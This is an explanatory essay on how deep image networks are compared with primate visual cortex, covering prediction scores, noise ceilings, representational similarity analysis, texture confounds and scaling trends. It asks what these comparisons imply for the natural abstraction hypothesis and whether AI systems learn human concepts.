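# What comparisons between deep networks and primate visual cortex imply for learning human concepts

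## What is being compared, and why might it tell us about an AI's concepts?

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Some learn to name the objects in photographs, and since the early 2010s neuroscientists have compared the activity inside these networks with activity in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. They began doing this to study the brain. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, are interested in the comparison because they want to know whether a capable AI will sort the world into the same categories that people do.

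Discussions of the subject often treat three increasingly strong claims as one: that a network predicts the brain's activity, that it has the brain's representations, and that it has human concepts. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of both systems and of what researchers can measure in them.

### The ventral stream

Signals from the retina pass through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and reach the cortex at the back of the head in an area called V1. They then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), on the lower side of the temporal lobe. This chain from V1 to IT is called the ventral stream, and primates depend on it to recognise objects. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) note in their review, *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, that damage early in the stream causes blindness in part of the visual field, whereas damage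 to IT can spare sight but impair the ability to tell complex objects apart. The stream is fast, with each area first responding about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. About 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, activity that depends on the image has spread through much of IT.

A neuron in V1 responds to something simple, such as an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes how neurons further along cover larger parts of the view and respond to more complicated features, until some in the front part of IT respond selectively to whole objects or faces. Even so, objects are identified by the pattern of responses across many IT neurons, rather than by one cell for chairs and another for cats. DiCarlo and colleagues describe a typical IT neuron that fired strongly to about a tenth of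 213 pictures of objects, and those pictures had no obvious feature in common.

The same review describes geometrically what the stream accomplishes. If each of *n* neurons is given its own axis, the population's response to one image is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A car's image on the retina changes whenever the car moves, turns or passes into shadow, and the points for all these images form a curved surface. In V1 the surfaces for different objects are tangled, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. In IT they are flatter and further apart, so a flat boundary can separate them. A car can then be identified by multiplying each neuron's response *r*ᵢ by a fixed weight *w*ᵢ and checking whether the sum Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ exceeds a threshold. A few hundred IT neurons are enough for this to work well. The stream only reorganizes information already present in the retina, so that a simple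 calculation can extract it.

Researchers record this activity in two main ways. In single-neuron recording, they insert a fine electrode into the brain and count the electrical pulses, or spikes, that each nearby cell fires after a picture appears. The method resolves individual cells and thousandths of a second, but it samples only a tiny share of the cells in an area, and most such data come from monkeys because it requires surgery. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires no surgery, so it suits healthy volunteers. It tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue that each hold hundreds of thousands of neurons, and these changes lag neural activity by several seconds. Yao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, scanned both monkeys and humans. They used deep networks to define 25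 dimensions of visual features, then mapped where in each species' brain the preference for each feature lay.

Recordings from cells in monkeys are much finer-grained than measurements of blood flow in people. DiCarlo and colleagues consider the lateral occipital cortex the likely human counterpart of monkey IT, but add that the correspondence is not well established. So a reported resemblance between a network and "the visual cortex" may rest on a few hundred cells in two or three monkeys, or on blood flow in people.

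### Image networks

An image network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, then adds the products and a constant *b*. In the most common design, it outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*). Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network may have from a few layers to well over a hundred.

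The weights start out random, and training sets them. With labelled pictures, the last layer produces a score for every category, and the training program measures how far the scores are from the right answer, then adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The standard labelled collection, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A tabby cat is category 281 in its usual numbering, and nothing in that number connects it with animals, pets or being alive. Training can also work without labels. One method makes two altered copies of the same photograph and adjusts the weights until both produce similar activity, while different photographs produce different activity. Another method blanks out parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.

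Most comparisons with the brain use convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters, often only three pixels wide, across the whole picture and applies the same weights at every position. Units in early layers therefore depend on small patches, and units in later layers, which combine the earlier ones, depend on larger patches. The resemblance to the ventral stream is partly deliberate, because the early designers borrowed from what physiologists had found in V1. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention calculates how much each square should draw on each of the others, so information from opposite corners can combine in the first layer. A convolutional network has a built-in preference for local detail, while any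 preference a transformer has for local detail must come from its training pictures.

### Representations and concepts

A representation is the pattern of activity with which a brain area or a network layer encodes an input. In practice it is a list of numbers, such as spike counts for a set of neurons or outputs for a layer of units. Most comparisons between networks and brains compare such lists. A concept is more than such a list, because it is a way of grouping things that a system applies to new cases and uses to make predictions or decisions.

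An experiment on monkeys illustrates the difference. In *Task Dependence of Visual and Category Representations*, McKee, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2014) used computer-generated animals that blended three model cats and three model dogs in varying proportions. Anything more than half cat counted as "cat". A monkey looked at one picture, waited a second, looked at another, and released a lever if both belonged to the same category. In other blocks of trials, it just looked at the same pictures and got apple juice for keeping its eyes still.

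The blends separate appearance from category. A picture that is 60 per cent cat is as far from one that is 80 per cent cat as it is from one that is 40 per cent cat, but only the step from 60 to 40 crosses the category boundary. A cell that encodes shape should change its firing by a similar amount on either step, whereas a cell that encodes category should change its firing abruptly at the boundary. The experimenters measured this with the index (*B* − *W*)/(*B* + *W*), where *B* is the average difference in a cell's firing between pictures from different categories and *W* is the average difference between pictures from the same category. The index is 0 if the cell's firing differs as much within categories as between them, and 1 if it differs only between them.

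They found that the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports rules and decisions, encoded the category more strongly than IT did. The prefrontal signal weakened when the monkeys didn't have to sort the pictures, while IT encoded visual features in much the same way whatever the task. Freedman and colleagues had introduced these stimuli in an earlier experiment, *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001). When they retrained a monkey to sort the pictures into new categories, its prefrontal activity reflected the new categories.

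So a monkey's IT provides visual information that can be used to form a category like "cat", and the same information can later be used for a different grouping. The human concept of a cat includes much more than the monkeys' rule about shapes. Someone who has it expects a kitten to grow into a cat and does not expect a china cat to eat.

A system can also apply the right word while grouping things by the wrong feature. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. The classifier would pass any test in which wolves stand in snow and dogs do not. The paper concludes more generally that a correspondence between a model's representations and human ones gives clues about the model's concepts but does not guarantee that it uses human concepts in a human way.

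### Shared or alien

The main case for expecting AI systems to share human concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction is a summary that discards most of the detail about a thing and keeps whatever is relevant to the rest of the world. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Let *X* be the full state of the gear, *Y* the state of something far away and *f*(*X*) the summary. The summary is a good one if P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)), meaning that someone who knows *f*(*X*) would learn nothing more about *Y* from the atoms.

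Wentworth's post divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains everything about it that is relevant at a distance. The second is that humans use these summaries in everyday thought and in words such as "tree". The third is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Any one of these claims could be false while the others were true. For example, the world might abstract well, but people might still categorize things in ways that depend more on their own needs.

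The amount of agreement the hypothesis predicts depends on how many good summaries there are. In a comment on the post, John Maxwell distinguished a "unique abstraction hypothesis", on which each phenomenon has one natural set of abstractions, from a weaker "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which several sets would serve. Maxwell accepted only the weaker one, pointing to rival schools within a single science. If abstractions are unique, an AI that understands trees has the human concept of a tree. If a limited number of abstractions would serve, the human concept is probably among those the AI could learn, but somebody has to check which one it learned. Wentworth replied to similar doubts from other readers that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People who have never encountered snow may lack the concept, but no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to "snow" for them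 to learn by mistake.

A more recent proposal also predicts convergence, but without the claim about the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but are alike because both animals had to swim fast. On this view, learners form similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, and those abstractions may diverge when the architecture or training changes.

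The rival expectation is that a capable AI's concepts will be alien, meaning that they work for the AI but cannot be translated into human ones in a faithful, usable way. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth quotes his description of an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In the extreme case Wentworth describes, nobody could express a human concept in the AI's internal terms. In a less simplified version, the translation exists but is so long that instilling it would take very high precision. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at 10 to 20 per cent.

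The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests three reasons an AI's concepts could differ from human ones. There may be many ways to divide up reality, and human needs and human brains may have determined which one people use. There may also be better abstractions for a given task than the human ones. Finally, the world may be fundamentally very different from how people picture it, so a system that models it more accurately would move further from human concepts.

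The answer matters for alignment because people state their instructions and values in human concepts. They care about trees, cars and other people, not about arrangements of particles. An AI told to protect humans can do so only if something inside it corresponds to "human". Rane and colleagues therefore argue that aligning concepts has to come before aligning values.

The two camps disagree more about other concepts than about visible objects. According to the essay on alien concepts, an advanced system that has learned to pick out dogs as people do is unlikely to drift towards something stranger, and trouble will probably come mainly from theoretical concepts and those that a system invents for special purposes. Yudkowsky, replying to Wentworth's 2024 post, allowed that an AI might well have recognisable thoughts about electrons. He expected the large differences to be in concepts whose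 boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up, including, in his view, human values.

Vision became the test case because it can be measured in monkeys, people and networks. An experimenter can show the same photograph to all three, record from each, and have each identify the object in it, then alter the photograph by a known amount and see which answers change. Every unit in the network can be inspected, and decades of physiology have established where to put electrodes in the monkey's brain to study vision, but nobody knows where to put them to study a concept like fairness.

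## How well do deep networks predict activity in visual cortex, and what does a good score prove?

When neuroscientists write that a network "predicts" the visual cortex, they usually mean that they fitted a linear mapping from the network's activity to the responses of recorded neurons, and that the mapping does fairly well on pictures left out of the fitting. Its accuracy on those pictures is called neural predictivity. This accuracy depends on several choices the researchers make, and those choices affect what a good score can prove.

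### From pictures to a score

An experimenter shows a monkey a few hundred pictures, many times each, and averages every neuron's spike count over the repeats. The experimenter then runs the same pictures through the network and stores the output of each unit in one layer. The data sets are small by machine learning standards. For example, *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) uses recordings from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, with 450 pictures, and from 211 neurons in V4, with 480 pictures.

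No unit in the network is known to correspond to a particular neuron, so experimenters predict each neuron's firing rate from many units at once. The predicted rate is *ŷ* = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, where *x*ⱼ is the output of unit *j*, and the constant *b* and weights *w*ⱼ are chosen to fit the recorded responses. But a layer can have tens of thousands of units, and when there are far more weights than pictures, some set of weights will reproduce almost any list of responses exactly, even random numbers.

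Researchers commonly restrain the fit in two ways. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + *λ*Σ*w*ⱼ², where *y* is the recorded rate and *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. Partial least squares first combines the layer's units into a few features, chosen to vary with the neural responses, and then predicts the neuron's response from those features. Yerxa and colleagues use 25 such features, but still list overfitting as a weakness of the approach because it models one biological neuron with thousands of artificial ones.

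Experimenters test the fit on new pictures. They might divide the set into ten parts, fit on nine, predict responses to the tenth, and repeat until they have tested each part once. The raw score for a neuron is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on the held-out pictures. Experimenters often repeat the procedure for each layer and report the best one. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, for example, the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half did, while the second half was better at predicting IT.

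The raw score understates how good the network is, because a neuron does not respond identically each time it receives the same picture. Write the recorded average as *y* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is the response that the picture reliably evokes and *e* is leftover noise. The neuron's reliability is *ρ* = Var(*s*)/Var(*y*), the share of the variance that depends on the picture. No model can predict *e* from the picture, so a model's correlation with *y* equals its correlation with *s* multiplied by √*ρ*. Even a perfect model therefore scores only √*ρ*, which is the noise ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling removes the handicap:

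corrected *r* = raw *r* / √*ρ*

Suppose the raw correlation is 0.56 and the reliability is 0.64. The ceiling is √0.64 = 0.8, so the corrected correlation is 0.56/0.8 = 0.70. Squaring it gives 0.49, which means the network accounts for about half of the explainable variance, the part not due to noise. Some papers report the 0.70 and others the 0.49, which makes the same fit look weaker.

The reliability is itself an estimate. One method splits the repeats into two halves and correlates the neuron's average responses in one half with those in the other. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full average is 2*h*/(1 + *h*), which is higher because averaging over twice as many repeats reduces noise. A value of 0.47 for *h* gives the 0.64 above. If the reliability estimate is too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1. In the lesion study, the corrected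 correlation was 0.95 for V4, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and 0.88 for IT. Squaring the IT figure gives 77 per cent of the explainable variance, far more than in other studies, so scores from different data sets and corrections are hard to compare.

The last step is to take the median over neurons. If the median is 0.70, half the neurons score below that, and some of them may respond to things the network does not encode at all.

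### Comparing geometry without a fitted map

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of pictures as alike, without a mapping between the systems. For every pair, the experimenter computes how much the activity patterns for the two pictures differ, and records the results in one table for the brain and another for the network. The score is the correlation between the tables, often a rank correlation.

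Suppose that in IT the distance between a cat and a dog is 0.2, between a dog and a car 0.8, and between a cat and a car 0.9. A network layer gives 3, 9 and 10 for the same pairs. The scales differ, but the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. The method doesn't require matching network units to neurons, and it can compare a network with a monkey's spikes or a person's blood flow.

The drawback is that RSA uses a layer's features in whatever proportions the network has them. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, give the example of two models of V1 that have learned to detect edges at every angle. One has equal numbers of detectors for each angle, while in the other, through a quirk of training, most units detect a single angle. Both have the same features, but they differ in which pictures they represent as similar.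 A fitted mapping would correct the proportions and hide this difference. Some researchers prefer to keep it visible. Diaz (2025), for example, used RSA without weights because results from more flexible procedures are harder to interpret.

### What the networks score

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) started the field with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from V4 and IT in monkeys viewing computer-rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds, with the objects varying in position, size and angle. They also built a convolutional network and trained it only to recognise objects, without using any neural data. Its top layer explained about half of the explainable variance in IT, and a middle layer did about as well for V4. Earlier models, including some that neuroscientists had designed to imitate the ventral stream, did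 much worse.

Two further findings made the paper influential. First, models that were better at recognising objects also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.87 in a plot, reproduced in Lindsey's *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, that runs from raw pixels through older models to the new network. This suggested that building a good enough recogniser would also produce a model of IT. Second, Yamins and colleagues found that the network predicted IT better than an idealised predictor that was given the correct category of every object. The network had therefore captured something about the neurons beyond object category.

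Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) reached a similar result with RSA in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They compared 37 models with IT in humans and monkeys. The models that were better at categorising objects also had a geometry closer to IT's, with pictures of the same category clustered together.

Many laboratories were testing many networks on different recordings, so a common measure was useful. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced one that combined how well a network predicted activity in V4 and IT with whether it confused the same objects as people do. The platform began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT and is developed by MIT Quest, an MIT research initiative, and EPFL in Switzerland. MIT Quest says anyone can submit a model or contribute a benchmark. The platform now covers dozens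 of data sets of neural recordings and human choices in vision and, more recently, language.

Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, puts the share of variance that networks explain in IT at about half, and notes that vision scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years, even though the networks became far more accurate. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* reports a similar score for V1, where the task is presumably easier. The best layer of a network trained on objects, the fifth of sixteen, predicted 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance, while the first layer predicted only 31 per cent.

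The scores have stayed level over time, and they also differ little between networks. Storrs and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights. Given five guesses at the object in a photograph, the worst network was wrong 20.9 per cent of the time and the best 4.9 per cent. The researchers compared each network with fMRI recordings from 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, which gives 1,891 pairs of pictures for RSA.

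They ran the comparison with and without fitting. To fit a network, they reduced each layer to its 100 main dimensions of variation, weighted these to match the human data, and then weighted the layers relative to one another. They tested the fitted networks on people and pictures not used in the fitting. Without fitting, every layer of every network fell significantly short of the noise ceiling, defined here as how accurately the other participants' data predicted one person's. Fitting improved the match by 124 per cent and made at least one layer in five of the nine networks statistically indistinguishable from the ceiling. Once trained and fitted, all nine performed about equally well, and depth made no measurable difference.

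The ceiling was low, however. It averaged a squared correlation of 0.16, so even a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.4 with one person's data. With so much noise and only 62 pictures, a network could reach the ceiling and still differ from the brain in ways the experiment could not detect.

Storrs and colleagues also tested each design with random weights, which hold no learned information about cats or cars. When they compared single layers without fitting, only five of the nine networks had any layer in which training produced a significant gain, even on a lenient test. The advantage was clearer over whole networks, where the trained versions explained 57 per cent more of the explainable variance. For V1, the title of a 2026 preprint on MIT Quest's list of work that uses Brain-Score, *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, reports that random networks do as well as networks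 trained by the standard method. So part of any score comes from the design and the pictures alone, and only the gain over an untrained network of the same design can reflect something the network learned.

The nine trained networks ended up as equally good models of IT, but this gives the natural abstraction hypothesis only limited support because their designs were similar. All nine were convolutional and had learned from nearly the same photographs with the same 1,000 labels. Storrs and colleagues attribute the result to what the networks share, which is many layers of filters that each cover a small part of the picture. Wentworth's claim concerns a wide variety of cognitive architectures, and these nine represent only a small part of that variety.

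### From a good score to a shared representation

Neuroscientists are still divided on whether models that predict brain responses will help to explain how brains work, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November. The most basic objection is logical. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023) argue that researchers often commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. These researchers reason that a network that works as the brain does will predict the brain's activity, so a network that predicts the activity must work as the brain does. The conclusion does not follow, because a network that works differently could make the same predictions, just as a quartz clock can accurately predict the positions of a pendulum clock's hands without having a pendulum.

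A network with exactly the representations of IT would reach the noise ceiling on every adequate test. The networks explain about half of what the noise ceiling allows, so none of them has exactly those representations. Few people ever claimed that they did. The claim worth testing is that networks and brains share a good part of their representations. Because this is a claim of degree, strict deduction from a failed prediction cannot settle it.

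Scientists seldom rely on deduction alone, and a defender of the scores can answer Guest and Martin that a successful prediction makes a hypothesis more probable without proving it. How much more probable depends on how often the prediction would succeed if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that 90 in 100 networks with brain-like representations would reach a certain score, as would 80 in 100 networks without them. Reaching the score then multiplies the odds that a network has brain-like representations by only 90/80, or 1.125. If 5 in 100 networks without them would reach it, the odds rise eighteenfold. The dispute therefore depends on how easily a network can score well without brain-like representations.

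Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that a network can easily predict neural activity without encoding the same properties as the neurons. Most benchmarks use pictures in which many properties vary together, instead of changing one property while holding the others fixed. Things with the same shape tend to have the same surface texture, as bears are furry and cars are shiny. A network that encodes only texture could therefore predict the activity of neurons that encode only shape.

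A network unit can predict a neuron's activity well while responding to a different property. Suppose the neuron fires for round things and the unit responds to fur. Half the pictures show something round, half show something furry, and 90 per cent have either both properties or neither. The correlation between the unit and the neuron is then 0.8, which explains 64 per cent of the variance, more than networks typically achieve in IT. Testing on held-out pictures from the same collection would not reveal the mismatch, because fur and roundness go together there too. Testing on pictures of round things without fur, or furry things that aren't round, would reveal it.

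RSA is open to the same objection. Marin Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed in simulations that two systems can have very similar geometries while relying on quite different features of the pictures. Bowers and colleagues conclude that researchers should test networks the way psychologists test people, with experiments that change one thing at a time. They add that networks do poorly on such tests.

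The journal published Bowers and colleagues' article with replies from other researchers. James DiCarlo, Schrimpf, Yamins and others who work with Brain-Score complained that the article offered no better model and avoided the public benchmarks. They proposed turning more experiments into benchmarks and testing every model on all of them. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about vision, and that one network's failure refutes only the hypothesis it expresses.

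Both replies have some merit. A model that takes in any picture and explains half the variance in IT has done something no verbal theory has. But neither reply shows that a high score on natural pictures rules out the texture explanation. Turning experiments into benchmarks would help only if each benchmark preserved what the experiment isolated, which it may not. One paper on MIT Quest's list, by Dujmović and colleagues (August 2026), concerns a Brain-Score benchmark for Gestalt perception, the grouping of parts into wholes. According to its title, networks that perform well on the benchmark "do not support human-like Gestalt processing".

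Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested the texture explanation directly in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who saw 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object cut out from its background, and a synthetic texture that kept the photograph's local patterns but scrambled the layout so that no object remained. Each picture appeared 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time. The researchers ran all the versions through four convolutional networks and one vision transformer, fitted the networks' geometry to the brain's by ridge regression, and tested the fit on 15 held-out people and 100 held-out pictures.

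When people looked at the original photographs, the network's responses to those photographs predicted their brain activity only marginally better than its responses to the scrambled textures did. The match between networks and people was closest when people were also looking at textures. Loke and colleagues conclude that the networks' ability to predict scalp recordings comes largely from a sensitivity to texture that networks and people share. An August 2026 preprint on networks and human visual processing states the same conclusion in its title, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026). It starts from the finding that more accurate networks do not reliably predict neurons better, which is hard to explain if the scores reflect a shared way of recognising objects.

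The Amsterdam result is strong evidence about what can make a model score well on scalp recordings, but weaker evidence about IT. Scalp electrodes pick up the summed activity of very large populations of neurons, so they may miss whatever smaller groups of IT neurons encode about whole shapes. The researchers also made their textures with an image network, so the textures keep the kind of information that such networks encode.

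*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) found no connection between how highly Brain-Score ranks a network as a model of vision and how closely the network's representation of textures matches human perception. A high score therefore does not seem to depend on human-like texture perception. De Paolis and colleagues suggest that people perceive texture partly by taking in its context, which networks trained to recognise objects do not capture. This result and the earlier one can both hold if what networks and brains share is a response to local patterns, at a stage well before anything a person would report seeing.

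Dimensionality is another candidate besides texture. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks whose activity spreads over more dimensions tend to predict visual cortex better. They measured this spread by the effective dimensionality, (Σ*λ*ᵢ)²/Σ*λ*ᵢ², where *λ*ᵢ is the variance of a layer's activity along its *i*th independent direction. If ten directions carry equal variance, the formula gives 10. If three directions carry variances of 8, 1 and 1, it gives 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one direction.

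Elmoznino and Bonner interpret this finding as a discovery about good visual representations, and report that networks of higher dimensionality were also better at learning new categories. A more sceptical reading is that a layer with many dimensions gives the linear mapping more features to combine, so some combination will resemble almost any neuron that responds to pictures. High dimensionality is not enough by itself, since random noise has many dimensions and predicts nothing. But a network may encode the features that a neuron uses along with many others that the brain lacks, and the fitting will give the extra ones little weight. Mineault cites work by Muzellec and Kar (2026) that supports this by showing that it is harder to predict a network's units from neurons than to predict neurons from the network.

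A harder test might separate good models from lucky ones if prediction scores cannot. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from surveys in which hundreds of models predict activity in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. It compares a network given ordinary training with a robust version of the same network, trained on deliberately altered pictures so that small changes would not affect its answers. Both versions predicted the responses of many recording sites in a monkey's IT about equally well.

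The researchers then used each version of the network to alter ten photographs, making series of 11 images that it predicted would raise or lower a site's firing in even steps. They showed these images to the monkey the next day. Predicted and actual firing correlated at 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one, averaged over five sites. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. When the researchers made images for which the two versions predicted different firing, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the actual firing.

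The ten sites come from two animals and are all in patches of IT that respond to faces, so the size of the gap may differ in other parts of the visual cortex. The group has since extended the method. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports from a larger evaluation that strong prediction does not ensure control. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026) describes image series meant to drive neurons far beyond their normal range of firing.

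The altered pictures may also help explain why the two versions differed. The robust network emphasised the contours of whole faces to raise a site's firing, while the ordinary one relied more on local texture such as hair and fur. In ordinary photographs a face and its hair nearly always appear together, so either feature would have predicted the neurons' responses.

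## Do more capable networks become more like the brain?

A network that explains half of the explainable variance in IT might be on its way to matching the brain, or it might already be as close as it will ever get. Only the trend across increasingly capable networks can distinguish these possibilities. If capable learners converge on natural abstractions, networks should match the brain more closely as they get better at visual tasks. If they develop alien concepts, the match should stall or fall once they are good enough to exploit patterns that primates don't use. Neither prediction is strict, because IT is not the seat of human concepts. But anyone who uses these comparisons to forecast what a far more capable AI will be like is extrapolating from the trend, so its direction matters more than any single score.

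An early study by Yamins and colleagues found that networks better at recognising objects were also better models of IT, which suggested that networks become more like the brain as they improve. Later studies have tested whether this still holds for far more accurate networks.

### Six hundred networks

Ready-made networks differ in design, training pictures and training method all at once, so it is hard to know why one scores higher than another. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks from scratch. They used convolutional networks, vision transformers and a recurrent network, which takes its own earlier activity as input. They varied the networks' size and trained them on ImageNet or on EcoSet, a set of about 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the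 objects people deal with. For some networks they cut the training set to a single picture per category.

They then used Brain-Score benchmarks to give each network a neural score, for predicting recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and a behavioural score, for confusing the same objects as primates do in 240 pictures. Both are corrected for noise, so a perfect score is 1. Two curves fitted the results:

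neural score = 0.48 − 0.55/*C*^0.16

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4/*C*^0.06

Here *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The last term in each formula is the shortfall, which shrinks as *C* grows. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the neural score rises from 0.30 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.08 to 0.39. A further thousandfold increase in computation would add 0.21 to the behavioural score but only 0.04 to the neural score, which cannot exceed 0.48.

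The behavioural curve has a limit of 1 but approaches it very slowly. According to its formula, a score of 0.9 would require about 10³² operations, ten trillion times as many as 10¹⁹. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

Adding training pictures helped more than enlarging the networks. With the full training set, the fitted score levelled off at 0.44 as the networks grew. When the training set grew instead, the score levelled off at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. The researchers estimate that someone with ten times the computation should use about five times as many training samples and a network twice the size. The kind of picture also mattered, as networks trained on photographs of places fell below the fitted curve and training on handwritten digits barely raised the score.

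Architecture mattered mainly when data were scarce. Standard convolutional networks scored fairly well before any training, while vision transformers started low and needed many more pictures to catch up. With enough data, the designs reached similar scores, and two methods of training without labels plateaued at the same level. These results support convergence more broadly than the nine similar networks studied by Storrs and colleagues, because transformers lack convolutional networks' built-in preference for local detail. However, the score on which the designs converge is well below the brain's.

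As the networks grew, they answered more like primates, but their activity became hardly any better at predicting primate neurons. This is a reason not to infer one kind of similarity from the other. Some of the behavioural gain is unsurprising, because systems that are usually right will usually agree, and Gokce and Schrimpf found that the behavioural score closely followed accuracy. But other experiments have found that networks' remaining mistakes have also become more like people's.

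### Accuracy beyond the human level

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report a trend that looks worse for convergence. In Brain-Score's data, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, where they explained about half of the neural variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted IT less well.

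The same pattern appeared in a second set of recordings, from monkeys that fixed their gaze on different points of a photograph in turn, which mapped how strongly each part of the picture drove the neurons. The networks came from TIMM, a public library that covers about ten years of computer vision. On a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture, 111 of them were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched inferotemporal cortex (IT) no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

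Higher accuracy and larger training sets went with a better match to IT, but only among the less accurate networks. Among the more accurate ones, none of the features examined made a difference, including the number of weights, number of layers, type of architecture and variety of training data.

The third comparison concerned which parts of a picture matter for recognising the object in it. In an online game called ClickMe, players teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most informative parts of each picture. These highlights form an importance map. Maps from different players agreed closely, and the highlighted regions helped people recognise objects more than regions that merely stand out did.

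A network's importance map shows how much its score for the category it has chosen would change if each pixel changed slightly. If *s* is that score and *x*ᵢ is the value of one pixel, this sensitivity is the derivative ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ. The researchers computed it for every pixel, smoothed the resulting map, and correlated it with the human map of the same picture. The best match came from a robust network, whose maps captured about half of the variance in the human ones. Agreement dropped steeply among networks more accurate than this one, some of which relied on backgrounds and even watermarks.

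The robust network at the peak may owe part of its lead to its training, which directly reduces sensitivity to small changes in pixels, and the derivative measures that same sensitivity. Part of the drop after the peak could then reflect the change from robust networks to ordinary ones rather than an effect of accuracy. The decline is also not inevitable, since Linsley and colleagues raised both kinds of match by training networks on the human maps.

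### A plateau or a decline?

The two groups agree that the neural match stopped improving, but only one reports a fall. They studied different networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs under matched conditions, mostly on one or two million images, and included no network like EVA-02. Linsley and colleagues used already trained networks that differed in many ways, though all of those from TIMM were trained last on ImageNet. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, which a monkey has no reason to tell apart. A network can therefore gain accuracy by learning distinctions that IT doesn't make, so ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure of capability.

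Linsley and colleagues' trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not the average network. Few networks reach the highest accuracies, and the best of a few tends to score lower than the best of many, so the lines could fall at high accuracy even if accuracy has no effect on the match.

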